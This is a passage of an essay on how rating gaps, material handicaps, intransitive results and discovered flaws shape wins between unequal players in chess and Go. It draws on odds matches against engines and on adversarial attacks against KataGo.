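Finally, the starting position must not be too bad. *Aiming at the Target* acknowledges that against a powerful enemy, greater intelligence may mean only that you "lose less badly". The rating formula assumes that both sides start with equal forces. Under that assumption, titotal put the chance of beating Stockfish at 1 in 1.3 million, but won when starting with an extra queen.

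### Is this any different from gravity or a thermostat?

The first commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* objected that people can also predict that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom without being able to calculate how it will bounce off the bumpers, yet nobody thinks gravity is intelligent.

Another commenter replied that you could work out from the probability of each bounce that the ball must reach the bottom, but you couldn't work out from the probability of each of Kasparov's moves that he wins. This is the RandomBlue argument again, and it holds only for an observer with limited computing power. A better reply is that a driver or a chess player finds a way around obstacles and a ball doesn't. If roadworks close a street, the driver takes another route, but if you raise the hole or put a barrier round it, the ball comes to rest somewhere else. A chess player will also give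 up a queen to force checkmate, whereas water doesn't flow uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later.

The thermostat is a harder case, because it does respond to obstacles. If you set it to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature for months ahead, but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The commenter who raised this example said there was nothing strange about knowing the result without knowing the actions. Every control system works this way, because it adjusts its actions to produce the result.

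This seems right, and most of it is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument. He says in the same essay that "intelligence" is too narrow a word for what he is describing, which also includes natural selection. You trust the thermostat because you know roughly how powerful the heating is and how cold the winters get. In a chess game, however, the obstacle is another player who is also choosing actions to get a result. Knowing that Kasparov wants to win helps very little, because Mr. G wants to win just as much, so the prediction depends on how their abilities compare.

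### The need for a track record

The same commenter said that we expect Kasparov to win because his past results show that he can beat ordinary masters. Without such evidence, the argument could become circular, because if "more intelligent" just means "more likely to win", then the more intelligent side is the probable winner by definition, and we learn nothing about any particular contest.

A chess rating summarises past games and makes testable predictions about new ones. For an opponent nobody has faced, you have to rely on indirect evidence, such as its results at related tasks or knowledge of how it works. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it searched the tree of possible moves for ways to win, so they were justified in believing that it would try to win and do so competently. But they could not infer from this whether it would beat Kasparov. It lost its first match against him and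 narrowly won the second.

Yudkowsky's TED argument faces the same difficulty. If an AI is better than humanity at everything that decides a conflict, it is reasonable to expect the AI to win even if no one can say how. The chess comparison explains why, but evidence that the AI is that much better has to come from elsewhere.

### What the prediction is worth when the gap is modest

The prediction is only as strong as the expected score. With a 100-point rating gap, the stronger player's expected score is 64%. At the 46% draw rate of the earlier example, that player wins only 41% of the time, so a prediction that they will win a given game is wrong more often than right. A prediction that they will not lose is right 87% of the time.

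Vinge's principle gives you no extra confidence about who will win. You can't predict every move of an opponent rated 100 or 1,000 points above you, so you learn very little about how likely you are to lose from being unable to foresee their moves. All your confidence has to come from the size of the rating gap.

Surprising moves also become harder to interpret. The good but fallible player in the table sometimes finds brilliant sacrifices and sometimes loses a queen by mistake. When such a player leaves the queen where you can take it, a mistake is about twice as likely as a trap. Neither is certain enough to assume, so it is worth taking the time to check whether you can safely capture the queen.

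## When does the higher-rated player fail to win?

Any forecast based on ratings allows for some upsets. A player rated 200 points lower still scores about a quarter of the available game points. But forecasts can also be wrong for reasons the rating formula ignores. The rating gap may be extrapolated far beyond any games actually played, or gaps may not add up, so that A's lead over B and B's lead over C don't predict how A will do against C. The stronger player may have a weakness that normal opponents never find, or both sides may play so well that nearly every game ends in a draw.

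### Very large gaps

Titotal's 1 in 1.3 million chance of beating Stockfish comes from putting ratings of 1100 and 3549 into the formula. The gap is 2,449 points, and 10 to the power 2449/400 is about 1.3 million. The formula gives an expected score, not a probability of winning, so the player would average one point, perhaps from two draws, in 1.3 million games. Playing that many ten-minute games without a break would take about 25 years.

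The figure also depends on the choice of curve. At this gap, Elo's original bell curve gives odds of about 1 in 400 quadrillion. Neither figure is a realistic forecast, because over so many games the engine's computer would crash far more often than a casual player would outplay it.

Records of real games stop being useful at much smaller rating gaps. The statistician Jeff Sonas examined 266,000 games played between 1994 and 2001 and found that a straight line described the relationship between rating gap and score well. For a favourite who plays White half the time, the line gives a score of 73% at a 200-point gap, where the formula gives 76%. At 400 points it gives about 96% against the formula's 91%, although a straight line is least reliable at its ends. Sonas applied the line only up to gaps of about 400 points and treated larger gaps as if they were that size. He also found that moving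 first is worth about 35 rating points, so a player rated 20 points higher should expect to score slightly less than 50% with Black.

FIDE similarly counts most gaps of more than 400 points as exactly 400 when it updates ratings. Its table gives the favourite an expected score of 92% at 400 points. With K at 10, a favourite who is really 800 points better therefore gains 0.8 points for a win, but would gain nothing if the full gap were counted. Such a player can gain about 0.7 points a game on average without improving. Ratings raised in this way are a poor guide to how large gaps affect results.

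Ratings are also hard to compare between people and engines, because games between engines can't show where engines stand relative to people. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, proved that the Elo system has a single set of ratings to settle on, but only if a chain of games connects all the players. The chain between today's engines and today's grandmasters runs mostly through old engines and old matches. Ratings within a closed group can also drift. The developers of the Go program KataGo warn that its ratings may be "mildly inflated" because its networks play only one another.

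Even if the gap to Stockfish were overstated by a thousand points, an 1100-rated player would expect to score only one point in about 4,200 games. Uncertainty about the rating gap matters more for top players. If Stockfish's lead over Carlsen at his peak were 600 points instead of 800, Carlsen's expected score would rise from about one point in 100 games to one in 33.

### Gaps that don't add up

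The formula assumes that you can work out how A does against C from how A does against B and how B does against C. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes a family of simple cases in which this assumption fails. Suppose A wins 55% of games against each of B and C, while B wins 95% against C. There are no draws, and each pair plays equally often.

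A has a winning record against both other players, which makes it the best of the three by any ordinary standard. But when each pair plays 100 games, A wins 110 in total and B wins 140. The ratings that best fit these results put B 77 points above A and A about 155 above C.

| Pairing | True win rate | Win rate predicted from the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 39% |
| A against C | 55% | 71% |
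| B against C | 95% | 79% |

B gets the top rating by winning heavily against C, so the formula wrongly predicts that B would beat A. A rating earned mostly against weak opponents can therefore overstate how well a player will do against a strong one.

Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player a second number, called consistency. A very consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. In their model, the gap in strength is multiplied by both players' consistency. Halving one player's consistency reduces a 400-point gap to an effective 200 points, which raises the weaker side's expected score from 9% to 24%. The same erratic play would lower that player's expected score against weaker opponents.

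The accuracy of a rating's predictions also depends on the mix of opponents. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. If ten copies of B join the group, the many close games against B outweigh the others, and the ratings predict that A will beat C only about 63% of the time. Engine rating lists are open to this distortion because they often include many versions of the same program.

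All these cases still have a best player, but a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, has none. Suppose A beats B three times in four, B beats C three times in four and C beats A three times in four. If all three meet equally often, they get equal ratings, and the formula predicts a 50% chance for each player in every game. If A and C never meet, A ends up rated 191 points above B, and B 191 above C. The formula then gives A a 90% chance against C, when the true figure is 25%. Hamilton and colleagues proved that when skill doesn't add up in the way the formula assumes, ratings depend on who plays whom, however many games are played. This is another reason to be careful with predictions about games between people and top engines, which are connected only through other players.

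Cycles seem to be a minor problem among strong chess players. Bertrand and colleagues analysed 4.7 million Lichess games between highly rated players and found that, among pairs who had met more than 80 times, results mostly followed a clear ranking. Results from the strategy game StarCraft II were less orderly, even among pairs who had played more than 200 games. However, Lanctot and colleagues cite work by Sanjaya and colleagues that found some cycles in human chess games.

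Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues suggested in 2020 that many games have the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many different styles at that skill level beat one another in cycles. The shape is wide in the middle, where many mediocre strategies have different strengths and weaknesses, and narrows at the highest skill levels, where only a few ways of playing are good enough. If this is right, choosing the right style should usually be less effective against a stronger opponent.

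A weaker side can use these effects when the rating gap is modest, and it needs only the records of past games to see which opponents suit it. In the three-player example, A is rated 77 points below B but should still be happy to play B. At a gap of several hundred points, the advantage from a favourable style would have to be enormous, and the Lichess results give no reason to expect that in chess.

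### A weak program that beats a superhuman one

Such a weakness does exist in Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. They capture stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board wins. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned mostly by playing itself. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker practised against a copy of KataGo that was no longer learning. The attacker had access to the moves KataGo's network favoured in any position, but not to the network's internal workings.

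The first attack exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without any search of future moves. Once KataGo followed a simple rule about when to pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers then trained a new attacker against the repaired version, and it exploited a much deeper problem. It gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances usually stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses shortly before the capture, often one move before.

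Searching further ahead helps KataGo only a little against the attacker. The usual measure of search is the number of "visits", roughly the positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best people, but the attacker won 97% of games. At 10 million visits, which would take more than an hour a move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

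The attacker is a terrible Go player. Amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo, which beats every amateur. Wang and colleagues count this cycle as evidence against the spinning-top picture, at least for Go. It is stranger than a cycle between rival styles of similar quality, because it connects a player near the bottom of the scale with one near the top.

People can copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Without computer help, he then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving KataGo nine free stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other people have since used similar attacks against several other leading Go programs.

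For comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played a three-game match against KataGo in July 2026 and received two free stones in each game. Those stones gave him a lead of about 17 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). He also had five hours per game, plus 30 seconds a move after that, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. Shin lost the first game badly. He won the second by 4½ points, after shrinking the open part of the board early and staying calm under KataGo's counterattack. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that he won the third by 11½ points. The comparison is rough because the versions and settings differed, but the best human needed two extra stones and a large time advantage to win by good play, while someone who knew the flaw could win even after giving away nine stones.

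### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo limited to 32 visits. But after more training against the new version, the attacker was again winning often, using a slightly different form of the ring attack.

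*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: more practice on hand-picked positions, nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other, and a different type of neural network, the vision transformer. Newly trained attackers beat all three. The table combines these results with those from Wang and colleagues and from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later work.

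| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo May 2023, some defensive practice | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo May 2023, some defensive practice | Ring, retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo December 2023, more practice | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
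| KataGo December 2023, more practice | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo May 2024, more practice again | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack was new. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot take one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The ring attacks, though, are variations of one attack that a novice can learn to defend against in minutes. KataGo played practice games on many examples and still failed when the shape changed slightly.

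Some of the defences did make attacks harder. Against the version that went through nine rounds, one freshly trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The final attacker in that series did better at high visit counts, but its training took 26% as much computing power as the defender's. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power. In their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to stop them. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

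The defences have not solved the problem as of 2026. In August, Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said that people could now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be stupid. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) that his method was to play chaotic moves, let the program follow along and slowly wear it down, even after giving it nine stones. Ke added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the flaw, but nobody can now test that claim. In the same month, KataGo's developers began moving its training to stronger transformer networks. The vision transformer in the earlier experiment had the same weakness, but no one appears to have published a test of the ring attack on the new networks.

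A weakness like this helps the weaker side only if they find it in time. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it, but the researchers know of nobody who exploited the flaw before they did. To find the ring attack, they used 14% as much computing power as it took to train KataGo, and they could play unlimited games against a copy of the program that never learned from them. An opponent who met KataGo for the first time in a single important game would have had neither the computing power nor the practice games.

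Once someone has found a flaw, exploiting it can take little effort, as Pelrine showed, but some attacks are harder to use. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' collection of games, includes Pelrine's win with a later method against KataGo limited to one visit. According to the collection, this method is hard for people to learn and needs more precision as the program searches further.

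### Positions that Stockfish misjudges

Stockfish has blind spots too, but the known ones are much less useful to an opponent. The drawn position that Stockfish scores as a win for White is a "fortress", a defensive set-up that the attacker cannot break into.

Fortresses come up in real games. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) describes a game from April 2025 in which Stockfish, playing White against Leela, rated its position as almost certainly winning. Leela gave up its queen and set up a fortress. Stockfish manoeuvred for dozens of moves, then sacrificed a rook to try to break through. The fortress held and the game was drawn after 132 moves, though Stockfish still won the match.

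According to the discussion under *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it does well in a long series of test games between versions of the engine. They have not changed how the engine handles fortresses because fortresses are rare, and code to detect them has not added enough strength to justify the complexity. One commenter thought it would be fairly easy to build a version that handled fortresses better but played slightly worse overall. Another pointed to composed puzzles that run for a couple of hundred moves, where people can follow the solution because every move is forced, while an engine gets lost searching the alternatives.

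A human opponent gains little from knowing this. The player would have to reach a fortress from a normal game, against an engine that is stronger in almost every other kind of position, and would only earn half a point for the draw. The post's author once found a drawn position that the engine had misjudged, but did so while solving a puzzle with a friend over several hours. Nobody has turned such positions into a reliable way of beating Stockfish.

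### Near-perfect play and draws

Extra skill also stops producing wins when the opponent makes too few mistakes to exploit. Hex is a clear example because a program called MoHex can play it perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones measured his programs against MoHex and found that the rating gap between random and perfect play grew by about 500 points each time the board got one row larger. The gap depends on the game, not the players. A small board allows only a few levels of skill, and a player can't use any ability beyond them.

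Nobody knows how far today's engines are from perfect chess, but the number of draws between the strongest ones suggests that they have little room left to improve. In AlphaZero's 100-game match against Stockfish in 2017, which people remember as a crushing victory, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Its score of 64% is equivalent to a 100-point rating gap. Stockfish lost only 3 of the 50 games in which it moved first.

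At higher draw rates, the rating gap almost disappears. Suppose 95% of games end in draws, as in top correspondence chess, and the stronger side wins all the rest. Its score is 52.5%, which corresponds to a gap of only 17 points, even if it plays perfectly. A player can also make a small error and still draw. Kaufman thinks Black can probably still draw with correct play after wasting one move early on, but should lose after wasting a second.

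Perfect play leads to a draw, but this helps only players who can play almost perfectly. Carlsen's one expected point in 100 games against Stockfish would most likely come from two draws. He doesn't draw more often because he makes mistakes that Stockfish can exploit, and a casual player makes far more. Correspondence players can draw against nearly anyone because they have time and engines to check their analysis.

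The weaker player's chance of drawing also depends on the starting position. Engines draw so often from the normal one that organisers of engine tournaments usually choose unbalanced openings and have each engine play both sides. Because one side starts at a disadvantage, the stronger engine has more chances to outscore the weaker one over the two games.

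## How much skill is a missing piece worth?

Skill and material both change the expected score, so you can measure one in terms of the other. If a player who starts without a knight scores 50% against someone rated 600 points lower, the knight is worth 600 rating points between those two players, though it may be worth far more or almost nothing between others.

### The price of a knight

Kaufman, who has played thousands of odds games, made these estimates in 2008:

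| Players | Rating gap that a knight cancels |
|---|---|
| Weaker player near International Master level | about 1,000 |
| 2400 against 1800 | 600 |
| 1800 against 1400 | 400 |
| 1400 against 1100 | 300 |
| 1100 against 900 | 200 |
| Average eight-year-olds | about 50 |

The 600 figure comes from Kaufman's games against students, when his own rating was about 2400. The figures for weaker players are looser guesses.

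Kaufman's explanation is that weaker players are more likely to lose a piece or more by mistake. If both sides are going to lose several pieces that way, starting with an extra one matters little.

A toy calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two equally skilled players make mistakes that shift the material balance by random amounts that follow a bell curve, and whoever is ahead at the end wins. One player starts with an extra knight, worth three points.

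| Typical swing from mistakes (standard deviation) | Chance that the extra knight wins | Equivalent rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 58% | 55 |
| 3 points | 84% | 290 |
| 1.6 points | 97% | 600 |
| 1 point | 99.9% | 1,150 |

The rows have the same extra knight and differ only in the size of the mistakes. If neither player ever made a mistake, the extra knight would win every game, and no number of rating points could measure its value. The calculation leaves out a strong player's skill at turning an extra piece into a win, which probably widens the differences further.

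In *The Evaluation of Material Imbalances* (1999), Kaufman studied nearly 300,000 games between players rated at least 2300 and compared their results with those their ratings predicted. A pawn was worth about 200 rating points, assuming that players who are a pawn behind have, on average, half a pawn's worth of compensation, such as better-placed pieces. Kaufman expected the value to be lower among weaker players and higher among grandmasters.

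Engines playing themselves give a cleaner test, because both sides have the same skill. In *Pawn odds*, Muller asked other chess programmers for a standard value for a missing pawn, and one reply quoted an experiment Kaufman ran with the engine Rybka. Rybka played itself a thousand times at each pawn handicap, looking eight half-moves ahead, which made it about as strong as a human master. On average, the handicap was worth 67 rating points for an edge pawn and 171 for any other pawn.

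In *Some handicap results and conclusions*, Kaufman ran a similar test with Komodo on a single processor thread, playing about 400 games at each handicap. Starting without the pawn in front of the king's bishop lowered White's performance by 390 rating points, and starting without two pawns lowered it by 831. So a pawn is worth 170 to 200 points at master level and perhaps twice that between top engines. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because the bishop's pawn was also the most valuable pawn in the Rybka test.

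### Subtracting the handicap from the gap

The simplest way to predict the result of an odds game is to convert the handicap into rating points and subtract it from the rating gap. If D is the gap and H is the handicap, the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(D − H)/400))

This is Hirshleifer's difference form with skill added, since each extra unit of force cancels a fixed number of rating points.

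Kaufman's 1999 article worked through an example with Kasparov, then rated 2815. With all the pawns still on the board, Kaufman valued a knight at 3½ pawns, which at 200 points each makes 700. Kasparov's fair opponent at knight odds was therefore someone rated 2115. The same method gives his expected score against other players:

| Opponent | Rating gap | Kasparov's score on equal terms | Effective gap at knight odds | Kasparov's score at knight odds |
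|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2315 | 500 | 95% | −200 | 24% |
| 2115 | 700 | 98% | 0 | 50% |
| 1915 | 900 | 99% | 200 | 76% |

Some evidence supports treating material and rating as interchangeable. *Value and Points Expectation* (2025), a set of University at Buffalo lecture notes, uses more than 100,000 positions from games between players rated about 2000 and plots the players' results against an engine's evaluation of each position. The results follow an S-shaped curve of the same kind as the rating formula, and the notes treat this similarity as a justification for giving odds.

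The notes also identify the model's main weakness, which is that H is not a constant, because the steepness of the curve depends on how good the players are. If you apply Kasparov's 700 points to a game in which an 1100-rated player gives a knight to a 900-rated player, the effective gap is −500 and the stronger player should score 5%, but Kaufman thinks the game would be even.

The curve also levels off before it reaches 0 or 100%. Even players with a hopeless position scored about 2.5%, because their opponents sometimes threw the game away. A score of 97.5% corresponds to a rating gap of about 640 points, so even an overwhelming material advantage is probably not worth much more than that between two players at this level.

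The value of an extra knight also depends on the time control. In the forum thread *so what is a fair GM handicap vs Rybka?*, Uri Blass reported Kaufman's 2007 estimates of the rating a human needs to break even against Rybka at knight odds. The estimates were 2400 in five-minute games, 2300 with five extra seconds a move, and 2000 at tournament pace. Extra time gives the human a better chance of keeping the extra knight.

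Finally, how much a handicap is worth depends on who receives it. In another thread, *Stockfish handicap match*, Kaufman noted that an engine called Benjamin did much better with an extra knight than other engines of similar rating, so no single value of H can be right for all of them.

### Why later pieces cost less

Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* equates one point of material with roughly 70 rating points, which seems far too low. It counts a knight as 3 points, a rook as 4.6, a pair of bishops as 7 and a queen as 9, so a missing knight would lower an engine's rating by only 210 points. A 3600-rated engine would still play at about 3400 and easily beat every human. Yet Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* puts the break-even rating at knight odds in classical chess at about 2600, 1,000 points below such an engine's rating on equal terms.

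The two figures probably measure different things. The developers used the 70-point rule to compare the difficulty of starting positions in which Leela was already missing at least a knight, so the rule would describe the effect of making a large handicap larger, not the effect of removing the first piece.

Kaufman's 2024 estimates for Carlsen show the same kind of decline. They assume rapid games and round Carlsen's rating to 2900.

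| Carlsen starts without | Material missing | Break-even opponent | Rating points per extra point of material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2900 | – |
| A pawn | 1 | 2600 | 300 |
| A knight | 3 | 2200 | 200 |
| A rook | 5 | 2000 | 100 |
| The queen (and plays Black) | 9 | 1400 | 150 |
| The queen and a knight | 12 | 1200 | 67 |
| The queen and two knights | 15 | 1000 | 67 |

The decline is uneven, partly because the ratings are rounded and partly because Carlsen plays Black in the queen row, but by the end of the table a point of material is worth about as much as in the Leela rule. The older Komodo estimates in *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs* (Gersenson, 2015) show a similar decline. A knight is worth 1,100 rating points and a queen 2,000, so the first three points of material are worth more than the next six.

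A likely reason is that larger handicaps suit weaker opponents, who benefit less from each extra piece. Other estimates Kaufman made in 2024 fit this explanation. A 2000-rated player can give a knight to someone rated 1637, who by interpolation can give a knight to someone rated about 1370. Kaufman's direct estimate for a 2000-rated player giving two knights is 1368. The second knight is worth fewer rating points than the first because it goes to a weaker player. This agreement shows only that one expert's estimates are consistent with each other, so it is not independent evidence.

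The 1,000-point drop to 2600 from giving the first piece may also be overstated if engine ratings are too high on the human scale. The 70-point rule is rough too. Under that rule, giving a queen and giving a queen for a knight differ by 210 points, but the same post puts the difference at more than 400 for earlier versions of Leela.

The picture reverses if you hold the weaker player fixed and ask how good the stronger one has to be. According to Kaufman's 2024 estimates, a player rated 2000 on Chess.com is an even match for:

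- a 2570 who gives a knight
- a 2846 who gives a rook
- a 3604 who gives a queen for a knight
- a 4000 who gives two knights.

Kaufman takes 4000 to be the rating of perfect play. Overcoming the first knight takes 570 extra rating points, and overcoming the second takes another 1,430. Engines built for odds games have since done better than the upper end of these estimates, but the general pattern is plausible. Fairly little extra skill can make up for a small disadvantage in force, while a large disadvantage takes much more.

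By these estimates, a 400-point rating gap is worth less material between stronger players. Carlsen at 2900 would be an even match for a 2500-rated grandmaster if he gave "pawn and move", a handicap that Kaufman values at about a pawn and a half. Between players rated 1800 and 1400, the same gap is worth a knight.

### What the pieces are worth at the start

The usual piece values are a poor guide to odds games. In the Jerusalem report, Kaufman argues that they are really endgame values and proposes others for the starting position:

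| Piece | Usual value | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | 3 |
| Bishop | 3 | 3.5 |
| Rook | 5 | 4, or slightly more |
| Queen | 9 | 8 |

The rook counts for less because it moves in straight lines and starts in a corner behind its own pawn, so it usually becomes useful only after exchanges have cleared some pawns. A knight can jump over other pieces and join the game on the first move.

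Kaufman had already found this effect in 1999. He suggested that for each pawn a side has beyond five, its rooks lose an eighth of a point and its knights gain a sixteenth. With all eight pawns on the board, a rook is worth less than 1¼ points more than a knight, compared with 1¾ on average. The grandmaster Roman Dzindzichashvili told Kaufman that he used to win money by offering generous betting odds and playing a queen and eight pawns against two rooks and eight pawns, all on their starting squares. Two rooks are normally slightly better than a queen, but not when they are stuck behind their pawns.

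The bishop's higher value probably comes from the advantage of having both bishops. One covers only light squares and the other only dark, so they never cover the same squares, and Kaufman found that having both was worth an extra half point. A player who starts without one bishop loses that bonus as well as the piece.

Kaufman therefore considers rook odds closer to knight odds than to two-knight odds. A player who chooses to receive rook odds because a rook is "worth 5" gets an advantage that may take thirty moves to come into play, which gives a much stronger opponent time to win material back.

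### The Rybka and Komodo matches

Matches between engines and strong players give a rough check on these estimates. In the table, "pawn and two moves" means that the engine starts without a pawn and the human makes two moves before the engine replies. At "exchange" odds, the engine starts without a rook and the human without a knight.

| Date | Engine and opponent | Handicap | Score, engine first |
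|---|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | Rybka, Jaan Ehlvest | Pawn | Rybka won |
| January 2008 | Rybka, Joel Benjamin | Draws count as wins for Benjamin | 6–2 |
| January 2008 | Rybka, Jared Defibaugh (2080) | Knight, 5'+5" games | 3½–1½ |
| March 2008 | Rybka, Roman Dzindzichashvili | Pawn and move | 4–4 |
| June 2008 | Rybka, John Meyer (2284) | Knight | 0–4 |
| July 2008 | Rybka, John Meyer (2284) | Pawn and three moves | 3–1 |
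| August 2008 | Rybka, Eugene Meyer (2443) | Pawn and two moves | 3½–½ |
| September 2008 | Rybka, Vadim Milov (2705) | None (2 games), pawn and move (2), exchange (4) | 3½–4½ |
| August 2015 | Komodo, Petr Neuman (2464) | Two pawns (5 games), pawn and move (1) | 2–4 |
| September 2015 | Komodo, Sergei Movsesian | Pawn and move (4 games), exchange (2) | 4½–1½ |
| January 2016 | Komodo, Hikaru Nakamura | Pawn and move, pawn, exchange, four moves | 2½–1½ |
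| September 2018 | Komodo, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave | Various | 4½–1½ |
| April 2020 | Komodo, David Smerdon | Knight | 1–5 |
| July 2021 | Komodo Dragon, Anthony Wirig | Knight | 3–6 |
| January 2022 | Komodo Dragon, Eugene Perelshteyn | Knight | 2–4 |
| January 2022 | Komodo Dragon, Ben Finegold | Knight | 2–4 |

John Meyer's two matches against Rybka are the closest thing here to a controlled experiment. He won every game with an extra knight, then lost 3–1 about a month later with an extra pawn and three free moves. The comparison isn't perfect because the developers were still improving Rybka between the matches. In *Rybka vs Meyer*, Kaufman (2008) concluded that a knight was too large a handicap to give a FIDE Master, and that players at this level needed one between the two.

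Defibaugh's official rating was about 200 points below Meyer's, but his defeat had more to do with the time control. Kaufman reported the match in a post copied to the thread *Giving knight odds to a GM not too far away?*. He thought Defibaugh, who played a lot of fast chess online, was about as strong as a FIDE Master at this speed. In the first game, Defibaugh could have claimed a draw but played on and lost.

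The humans who did best usually simplified the game. After two draws with two extra pawns, Neuman began building a solid pawn structure and forcing exchanges, and won three endgames in a row. He then asked for a smaller handicap and lost in 34 moves. Smerdon writes in *Knight Slays Dragon* that he decided his best strategy was to simplify "at all costs", even when a different move was objectively stronger. In one game he spent almost a third of his time on a move that gave up a fine bishop to exchange queens. He lost his first game to a blunder and won the next five. According to Doggers, in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*, no grandmaster had previously accepted knight odds in a formal rapid match.

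The four matches from 2020 to 2022 together give a rough estimate of how many rating points a knight is worth. Komodo scored 8 points out of 27, or 30%, which corresponds to playing 150 points below its opponents. If the four grandmasters averaged about 2500, Komodo's performance rating was about 2350. Estimates of its rating on equal terms in the mid-2010s ranged from 3300 to 3400, so playing without the knight lowered its rating by about 1,000 points, which agrees with Kaufman's figure for strong opponents. With so few games, luck alone could shift the result by 150 points or more in either direction. The versions of Komodo that played these matches were also stronger than those rated in the mid-2010s, which would make the drop somewhat larger.

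Kaufman's earlier calculation gave a much higher figure. Komodo was performing in the low 1900s at knight odds, and from its evaluations he estimated that the missing knight was worth about 1,460 points. Part of the difference comes from the time control, since Komodo's standard games then allowed 45 minutes a side plus 15 seconds a move, compared with 15 minutes plus 10 seconds in the later matches. The engine's style of play may matter as well, because the value of a missing piece depends partly on how well that style suits the opponent. In the *Stockfish handicap match* thread, Kaufman said that one version of Komodo Dragon did better against humans, while the standard version did better when giving knight odds to other engines.

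## Can an ordinary player with an extra queen beat the strongest engine?

In a series of odds games against Stockfish 14 in 2023, a casual player called titotal, rated about 1100, won nine out of ten when the engine started without its queen. People have since argued about how much of that result was due to the missing queen and how much to Stockfish.

### The games

titotal removed pieces in the Lichess board editor and then played the site's strongest computer level, which was full-strength Stockfish thinking for one second a move.

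| Stockfish starts without | titotal's lead in material | Games | titotal's result | Plausible long-run win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 30% | 10 | 9 wins | 56% to nearly 100% |
| Two bishops | 18% | 4 | 2 wins | 7% to 93% |
| Rook | 15% | about 50 | 1 win, 1 draw | under 0.1% to 10% |
| Knight | 8% | a few | no wins | – |

The last column is a 95% confidence interval, the range of win rates that the results don't rule out. Four games at two-bishop odds are too few to narrow that range much. The rook figure is based on rough counts (about 20 games before the first draw and 30 more before the first win), and titotal had practised a lot by the end. All the results come from one player, whose rating is a guess. An online calculator converted Lichess ratings of 1200 in blitz and 1600 in rapid to a FIDE rating of 1100, and a commenter on the LessWrong version of titotal's post was sceptical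 of such conversions. Still, the difference between the queen and rook results is much too large to be luck.

titotal's method had two parts. One was to avoid blunders by keeping every piece protected and checking for simple tricks, such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. The other was to exchange pieces at every opportunity. At the start, titotal had 39 points of material against 30. If all the bishops and knights come off the board, the count is 27 against 18, a lead of 50%. If the rooks go too, it is 17 against 8, more than double.

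These exchanges leave the difference at nine points, so they help only if the ratio of forces matters, as it does in Tullock's contest function. The ratio matters in chess because a player needs pieces to trap pieces. Stockfish caught titotal out many times in the queen games, but it never had enough force left to win back the whole deficit before the exchanges were complete.

titotal won half the games with two extra bishops but only one in fifty with an extra rook, although the usual count makes two bishops worth only one point more than a rook. Kaufman's values for the starting position, which put two bishops at 7 points and a rook at about 4, fit these results better. titotal had usually lost most of the material lead by the time the extra rook came into play.

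In one of the lost games, titotal was still three points ahead and spotted a trap that threatened the rook. titotal avoided it with a move that allowed a second trap, in which a knight check drove the king to a square where a bishop could attack both king and rook. Only one rook move would have kept the advantage. In the one game titotal won, early exchanges led to an ending where each side had a knight and titotal had two extra pawns.

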